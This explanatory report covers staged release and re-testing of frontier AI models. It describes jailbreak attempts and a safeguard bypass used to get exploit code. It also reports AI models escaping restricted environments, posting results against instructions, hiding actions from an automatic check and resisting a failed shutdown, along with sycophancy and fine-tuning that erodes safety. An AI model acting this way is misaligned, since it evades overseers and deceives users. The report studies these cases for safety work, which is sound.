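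The company's main evidence was that testers had failed to break the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards for a whole class of harmful tasks. Another outside tester sent harmful requests in single messages, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

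The British result deserves more weight than the 1,000 hours. If a skilled team gets part of the way in a short time, a team with more time may well get further. Anthropic accepted this. It thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could stop an attacker before much harm was done. It therefore began storing all traffic to these models for 30 days, even though this deterred some business customers. The case for release depended on catching attackers as well as blocking them, but most published tests measured only blocking.

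Two months of use by the Glasswing partners provided almost no evidence about whether Fable 5's safeguards would prevent misuse, because the partners used the model for the kind of work those safeguards block. Their results did show how much damage the model could do if misused.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. The change in the final week was probably less abrupt than it looks, because Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, and testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. A more serious problem is that Anthropic had not announced in April what result would be good enough. Outsiders could see that the safeguards had improved, but not whether they had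 passed a test or the company had simply decided they were adequate.

The release also came before defenders had used their head start to fix most of the flaws. Eighteen days earlier, maintainers had fixed only one in seven of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. This matters little if the safeguards hold, because the public then can't use Fable 5 to find the remaining flaws. If the safeguards fail, attackers get the same tool as defenders while most of the flaws are still unfixed.

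### What the safeguards cost users

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This creates a *safety margin*, so an attacker who gets slightly past the limit still reaches only harmless or borderline answers. The caution in the certification rule serves the same purpose.

Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a classifier, but nearly all of the affected users may have been innocent. If 4% of sessions trigger one and one session in 10,000 is malicious, then 400 of every 10,000 sessions go to the weaker model, and at least 399 of those are harmless.

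Biologists lost the most, because Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure that this was enough, because the new models could do more real laboratory science and it was worried about well-funded attackers. When nobody knows where the danger begins, a cautious rule is to close the whole field and reopen it piece by piece. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company later changed the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms substantially.

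### Nineteen days offline

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern behind it.

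Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, some from other companies, and found that they could do the same.

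The dispute was partly about what the safeguards had to achieve. The government seems to have treated a successful bypass as reason enough to withdraw the model. Anthropic asked whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not already get elsewhere, and pointed out that companies could hardly release any new model if every bypass were disqualifying. But under Anthropic's test, the accepted level of danger can keep rising if each developer may release a model only slightly more dangerous than those already available.

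Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity.

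If the old safeguards were that strong, keeping the model offline for 19 days probably added little safety. Anthropic could have added the classifier while the model was running. But officials may not have known this on 12 June. The promises may also prove more valuable than the shutdown.

The withdrawal was clumsy because Anthropic could switch the models off immediately for everyone, but not for one group of users. Other companies that may need to withdraw part of a deployment should build the means to do so before they release that part.

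A deployer should also decide beforehand which discoveries justify a shutdown. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on how far it goes beyond existing tools, so it would lead to a repair rather than a shutdown.

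### The restricted stage continues

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. It did the same with version 5.2 of each model in November. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to the restricted models through verification programmes, but seven months after Glasswing began, no model without the safeguards is generally available.

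Anthropic kept improving the restricted product in the meantime. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about two-thirds less, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model scored 76.3% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1.

On the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Opus is part of Anthropic's ordinary product line, yet it outscored the restricted model of September. Anthropic now requires security teams to apply for the advanced cybersecurity abilities of Opus 5.5 as well. A restriction on Mythos alone would have stopped serving its purpose within months, so the limits have to apply to users and tasks rather than to particular models.

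### A long-running model among OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's restricted stage took place inside the company. In May 2026 it announced that one of its internal models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had built the model to work on its own for very long periods, and gave staff limited, monitored access to it.

The model's persistence made it useful but also caused problems. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got through. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which the model was told to share its results only within the company, but escaped its restricted environment and posted them publicly. In another case, it disguised part of what it was doing so that an automatic check would not notice.

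Existing tests had missed this behaviour because they were designed for shorter work. If a model has a 0.5% chance of breaking a restriction in each hour of work, a one-hour test will reveal the problem only about once in 200 tries, but a 48-hour run has about a 21% chance of including a violation. The real model was probably harder to test than this example suggests, because it sometimes needed time to find a weakness, including an hour in the case of the public post.

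The checks that were supposed to stop the model had a similar weakness. They evaluated each action separately, so they could miss a series of individually acceptable actions that added up to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model became worse at remembering its instructions during long runs, and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause the session until the user reviews what happened, and gave users better tools for inspecting the model's work.

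Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Staff then used the model for several weeks, and it never seriously evaded the safeguards.

That was enough to justify resuming limited use, but not much more. OpenAI did not publish the number of recreated cases or later sessions, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The recreated cases also came from failures OpenAI already knew about, so they are a good test of whether it had fixed those failures but a weak test of whether the monitor would catch a new kind of failure.

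The drawbacks were modest. Staff lost access to the model for a time, and the first version of the safeguards interrupted too much harmless work, so OpenAI has been adjusting it. But the company learned something it could hardly have learned from the old tests. The staff were also doing useful work, and the length and difficulty of that work exposed the failures. Short, artificial tasks would have been safer but less informative. This is a good argument for interleaving, provided that there are few users and someone is monitoring the model.

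OpenAI quickly took the public post down, but other researchers had already seen the method, and several used it to set records in a public competition. The method was harmless. If it had been dangerous, suspending the model afterwards would not have helped.

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI stopped more of its work in August, after the July breach and the early evidence about Astra. For two weeks it halted reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release while it made its research systems more secure and extended its monitoring. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

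Under the new rules, the monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must stop the run, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. A dangerous run could continue for an hour after detection even if everyone followed the rules.

On 20 September, a research model in a restricted environment contacted an outside service. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

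OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and planned to resume only after checking its fixes and completing further simulated attacks. It also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the company had its strongest models attack the strengthened environment and that they found further weaknesses, including new routes to the internet.

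The failed shutdown shows that a written shutdown procedure must also work in practice. A developer can test its procedure with unannounced rehearsals on real jobs before giving a model more freedom.

Anthropic argued in August that it did not need a pause, pointing to a 186-page risk report and saying that its safeguards were sufficient as long as they held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That is a demanding condition, because models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already been in security incidents by then, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), published by Rep. Lieu's office. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that, despite their differences in tone, Anthropic and OpenAI were both releasing models to selected partners first and neither was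 stopping.

### The argument against delaying only the public release

While Anthropic and OpenAI held models back from the public, their own staff could keep using them. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published on the blog AI Futures Notes in summer 2026, argues that this can make the world less safe. It recommends against delaying a public release unless the developer also slows its internal use and development of AI.

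Suppose a company's unreleased model has harmful goals that nobody has noticed, and it does much of the research on its successor. It could give the successor the same goals. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, the successor may be able to pass by behaving well during the tests, or to influence the people who decide on its release. A check before public release comes too late to prevent this. The developer would have had to act when it first let a model do the research. The same reasoning applies if the model is secretly loyal to a few people in the company.

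Delay also keeps the public from knowing what AI can do. Governments and outside researchers judge AI by the models they can use, so they underestimate it and prepare too little. Meanwhile, only the company benefits from the strongest system. According to the essay, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since 24 February, 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the illustration in Anthropic's policy, it nearly doubles in 15 weeks.

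The author concedes that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term and might make it easier to slow development later. Public release also helps competitors, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers, and the author thinks this may be the greatest drawback of releasing early. The author still thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because a model of that strength posed little risk of a global catastrophe.

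Events in 2026 support the first half of the argument, since three models affected people outside the companies developing them before going on sale. OpenAI's long-running model caused its problems during staff use, and the model that escaped in September was still in research. Meta reported that a model in development had hacked another organization's system after an outside testing company misconfigured a test.

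The same events do not show that earlier public release would have been safer. Releasing an unprotected Mythos in February would have helped attackers find the same flaws as defenders, when maintainers needed about two weeks to fix each serious one. That could have caused a great deal of theft and disruption without amounting to a global catastrophe. Releasing OpenAI's long-running model early would have given the public a system that ignored restrictions, before anyone had built a monitor to catch it.

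Restricted release to outsiders is a possible middle way, although the author suspects that it misses most of the benefits of going public. Glasswing raised public awareness more than this suggests. Anthropic credits it with starting wide discussions in governments and the software industry about what AI can do to computer security. The author is probably right that restricted release does little to uncover hidden goals, because partners busy repairing their own software are not looking for them.

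Outside researchers could look for problems without a public release if developers gave them enough access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised some researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Limiting that access strengthens the case against a long private stage.

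The effects of staff use depend on what the staff do with the model. If they use it to answer email and repair the company website, a 15-week delay gives the company little advantage and may reveal faults, as OpenAI's did. If the model is helping to design and train its successor, staff use may be the riskiest use of all, even with few users. The author would even have companies publicly release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research. That would prevent a secret lead, but the public would get the models before the developer had seen them do much real work.

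A developer can avoid both problems by treating research on the next model as a separate use that needs its own approval. Staff would first use the model for ordinary tasks under close monitoring, and vetted outsiders could follow. The model would start work on the next model only after passing tests designed for that use. If the developer then found the model too risky for the public, it would have to show why the same evidence did not rule out using the model for research.

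## How optimizing for usefulness can void earlier safety tests

StageOpt's second stage only chooses among certified settings, so each stays as safe as before. AI developers usually optimize by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or connecting it to new tools, all of which change the system that the testers examined.

Suppose the coding company has certified unattended runs of three hours. Customers complain about unfinished jobs, so the company trains the model to finish more of them. The new model may finish more jobs partly because it has learned to work around a blocked command instead of stopping to ask. Runs still last three hours, but the old tests no longer show that those runs are safe.

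### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

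A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the fault to a combination of changes. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others involved the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding their approval probably made the problem worse.

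The update scored well on OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

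The A/B test was less independent of the training than it looked, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to earn approval will tend to earn it in a trial too, whether or not its advice is good, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It decided that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.

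That last change is probably the most valuable. The new tests will catch sycophancy, but the next fault may be one that nobody has a test for. In April, the testers' unease was the only evidence before the launch that something was wrong.

### How harmless training weakens safeguards

Most companies adapt a model by *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Even harmless examples can make the model less safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, taught small open models three ordinary tasks in succession: writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and tested each model with 240 harmful requests.

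Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8% of the harmful requests before the training and an average of 33.5% after it. Mistral-7B, which had weak safeguards to begin with, went from 52.1% to 68.7%. Both models ended above their starting rates in every task order. The effect of a task also depended on what came before it. When the science questions came first, they raised Llama's rate only to 10.4%, but when they came last, the rate ended at 47.7% on average. A developer therefore can't test a set of training data once and assume it will have the same effect on every later version of a model.

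Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report an even larger loss in *SafeAnchor*. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code, its safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 out of 100. This may be partly because safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. It teaches the model to begin with a refusal, and later training can easily change how answers begin.

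Other evidence is more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from and found no significant overall benefit to safety. One family became consistently safer, while three others became less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that changing the test questions or the program that judges the answers can change the safety verdict on a fine-tuned model. Some fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers, which automated judges could not classify reliably. The size of the loss in any single study is therefore uncertain, but a developer who can't predict whether fine-tuning will make a model more or less safe has good reason to test again.

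### Harm that a refusal test misses

Retesting refusals alone is not enough. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes the user had not asked for. On a selected set of harmless questions, 20% of the model's sampled answers were then harmful or hostile, compared with 0% before. For example, it recommended that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Models trained this way typically still refused openly harmful requests, so they could have passed a standard refusal test.

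Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content.

The coding company would train its assistant on some insecure code without meaning to, because it tunes the assistant on edits that programmers accept, and busy programmers accept some code with security holes. Every example in the experiment was insecure, so the company would have to test whether a few insecure edits among thousands of secure ones would do the same damage.

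Training a model to change its tone can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the answers in a set of real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content, then trained five models on them. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and their scores for general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, apart from one small model's. Training two of the models to be cold and direct instead did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it, so warmth seems to have caused most of the added errors.

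Ibrahim and colleagues also got a similar but weaker and less consistent effect by instructing two models to be warm, without retraining them. A company that retests only after retraining would miss this effect.

Optimizing a model for sales or attention can itself make the model less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour, such as misleading claims about a product, increased in nine cases out of ten. In the largest increase, disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Most of the other changes were much smaller. The second model's misleading sales pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, and its disinformation on social media fell. Real customers may also punish deception more than simulated ones do.

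### Twenty variants and one test

A company that optimizes its product usually tries many versions. Suppose it makes 20 versions that are all unsafe, and its safety test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe versions. If the errors are independent, the test has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of catching all 20 and a 64% chance of passing at least one. The company will then release an unsafe version with a genuine test result to support it.

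The danger depends on how the variants arise. Suppose that one variant in ten is safe, and that the test passes every safe variant and 5% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 variants, 100 safe ones and 45 unsafe ones would pass, so a variant that passes has a 69% chance of being safe. That chance stays the same however many variants the company tries, provided it discards each failure and starts again with an unrelated idea. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses this reasoning to argue that a test kept for the end of training stays informative. If engineers instead study the failed cases and adjust the model until it passes, they may teach it to satisfy the test without making it safe, in which case the 5% error rate no longer applies.

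Choosing the variant with the highest score creates a related problem, because that score is usually partly due to luck. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes repeated attempts to improve a harness, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. Three accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they were selected, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when the researchers measured them again. These scores measured usefulness, but a company that picks the variant with the best safety score would overestimate its safety margin in the same way.

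An interleaved order creates more of these occasions. If the coding company tests five variants a month, it tests 60 in a year. If six of those are unsafe, the chance that at least one of the six passes is 26%. A company that builds one version and tests it once has a single occasion for such an error. (An expand-first company that quietly discards 59 versions before its launch has as many as the interleaving company.)

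Interleaving can also make an error last. *AutoLR* (2026), a paper on automated experiments on recommendation systems, describes a ratchet in which a wrongly accepted change becomes the baseline for later trials. If an unsafe variant of the coding assistant passes in March, the company builds April's variants on it and compares their safety with March's, so an April variant that is just as unsafe shows no change in safety.

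### Many small steps

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results show how such comparisons can mislead. When Llama-3-8B was trained first on the science questions, then on code, then on German summaries, its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 10.4%, then 22.1%, then 27.9%. A company that allowed each version to be up to 12 percentage points worse than the last would have approved all three, although the final rate was nearly five times the original.

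Smaller steps are hard to detect. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and each monthly update raises that rate by two percentage points. The company would need to try about 3,800 random requests on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting one such step. After six months the rate is 22%, and 240 requests on each version would give about a 95% chance of detecting the difference from the original. Comparing each new version with the last fully tested one is therefore safer than comparing it only with its predecessor, and it requires fewer test requests.

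Testing each change separately also leaves their combinations untested, as the GPT-4o update showed. Four changes can form 11 combinations of two or more. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns of the same problem with adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. Merging several adapters may invalidate the assumptions behind each one's tests, and an apparently harmless adapter may gain more power once it is part of a working agent.

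### A large certificate that ages

Suppose the expand-first company spends its six months testing one version of its model, then tunes that model every month for a year. By the end, every permission it has granted rests on tests of a model that no customer uses any more, and one bad update could have undermined all of those permissions. An interleaving company has tested at least its most recent permission on a model close to the current one, though the tests behind its older permissions may be just as out of date.

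Customers may not notice that a model has become less safe. *SPQR* (2025) found that a model's output quality often stayed the same or improved after harmless fine-tuning, while harmful behaviour returned. Sales figures and satisfaction scores would then look healthy.

More thorough testing at the start can't solve this. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers can guarantee that the model will stay safe after an update. Two models can give identical answers to every question and still react differently to the same training step, because their parameters differ. The researchers also built language models that passed standard safety tests but became severely misaligned after a single step of harmless training. They deliberately trained the models to do this, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not that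 ordinary models are this fragile.

The company could avoid the problem by leaving the tested model unchanged and optimizing other things, such as the product's price, its layout or which certified jobs to promote. This is the closest equivalent to StageOpt's second stage. But the company would give up the gains from further training, which for many AI products make up most of the possible improvement.

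### Which changes should trigger new tests

A company that changes its model needs a list of changes that require re-verification. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI gives three examples for models covered by EU law: further training that materially changes what a model can do, new uses or connections that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. If one of these undermines the case that the risk is acceptable, OpenAI reassesses the risk and updates its report. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Between these reviews, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated version.

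The word "materially" makes these triggers hard to apply, because a developer often has to test a model to find out whether a change was material. The lighter tests can help determine this, but OpenAI says only that it may run them. The GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered a full assessment, since it changed the model's manner more than its abilities. The framework is meant for catastrophic risks, so a company needs a broader list of triggers for its ordinary products.

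Such a list should include changes that leave the model itself untouched. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a system can adapt to its scoring method through revised prompts, stored memories or the way it selects among several answers. The coding company's list could look like this:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New price or page layout | None |
| New standing instructions, memory or method of selecting answers | Short test of every permitted use |
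| New tool, new group of users or longer runs | Full test of each use affected |
| Retraining, a new reward signal or several changes combined | Short test of every permitted use, and a full test of the riskiest |
| Serious incident, or too much total change since the last full test | Full test of every permitted use |

The short tests make it practical to retest after every update. If a full test takes four weeks for each use, repeating it for four uses after each of 12 monthly updates would take 192 weeks of work a year. Running a two-day short test after each update would take 24 days. The short test will miss more problems, so the company still has to repeat the full tests from time to time.

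The tests should also cover more than refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of bad behaviour, and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one of the same kind. These comparisons make it easier to tell what the training caused from what the model was already doing.

### What the other safeguards cost

Held-out tests, which the people improving the model never see, reduce the selection problem. If the 20 unsafe variants each had to pass a second test with the same 5% error rate, the chance that any of them passed both would fall from 64% to about 5%, provided the tests differ enough in method that their errors are unrelated. Anthropic did something like this when it had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of failure in models. The agents worked with one set of tests, and the researchers then tried the best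 methods on another set and in open-ended audits.

A second test also rejects more safe models. If each test independently fails 10% of safe models by mistake, the two together fail 19%. A held-out test becomes less reliable with use, because engineers learn a little about it from every result. The company has to keep writing new questions, which is expensive when they require experts in security or medicine.

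Separate teams for testing and product make it easier to keep those questions secret. The testers could tell the engineers that a model failed on database deletions without showing them the exact cases. This slows repairs because the engineers can't see exactly what went wrong. But if they saw the cases and trained on them, the testers would need new ones. Separation also achieves little if managers can overrule the testers, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o.

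A limit on total change deals with the slow decline. Guo and colleagues tested their model after each round of training with 200 harmful requests and compared the result with the original model's. If the refusal rate had fallen by more than 5%, they gave the model extra safety training. The tests took about 15 minutes of a nearly eight-hour run, and only 3 of 15 rounds required the extra training. With this check and a method that steers training away from the parts of the model most important for safety, Llama-2 ended with a safety score of 85.2 instead of 43.6, still 6.2 points below the original. Some of the loss may have been in truthfulness or bias, which the score included but the check did not measure.

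Repairing a model can make it less useful. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into each round of Mistral's training, its compliance with harmful requests fell to 1.0%, but it also refused 66.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, up from 13.0% in the original model. When they instead trained it to imitate the original model's responses on the same examples, it complied with 46.7% of harmful requests and refused 18.1% of the harmless ones. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between the methods, so a company that looked only at those scores would not have noticed the extra refusals.

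In case a fault gets past all these checks, the company has to keep the previous version ready to run, along with the instructions and tools it was tested with. Restoring that version means customers lose any real improvements in the update. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o even though it controlled the servers. Releasing an update more slowly reduces the number of people affected, but only if the company's measurements can detect the fault. The first users of the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it, so a longer trial with the same measurements might only have delayed the mistake.
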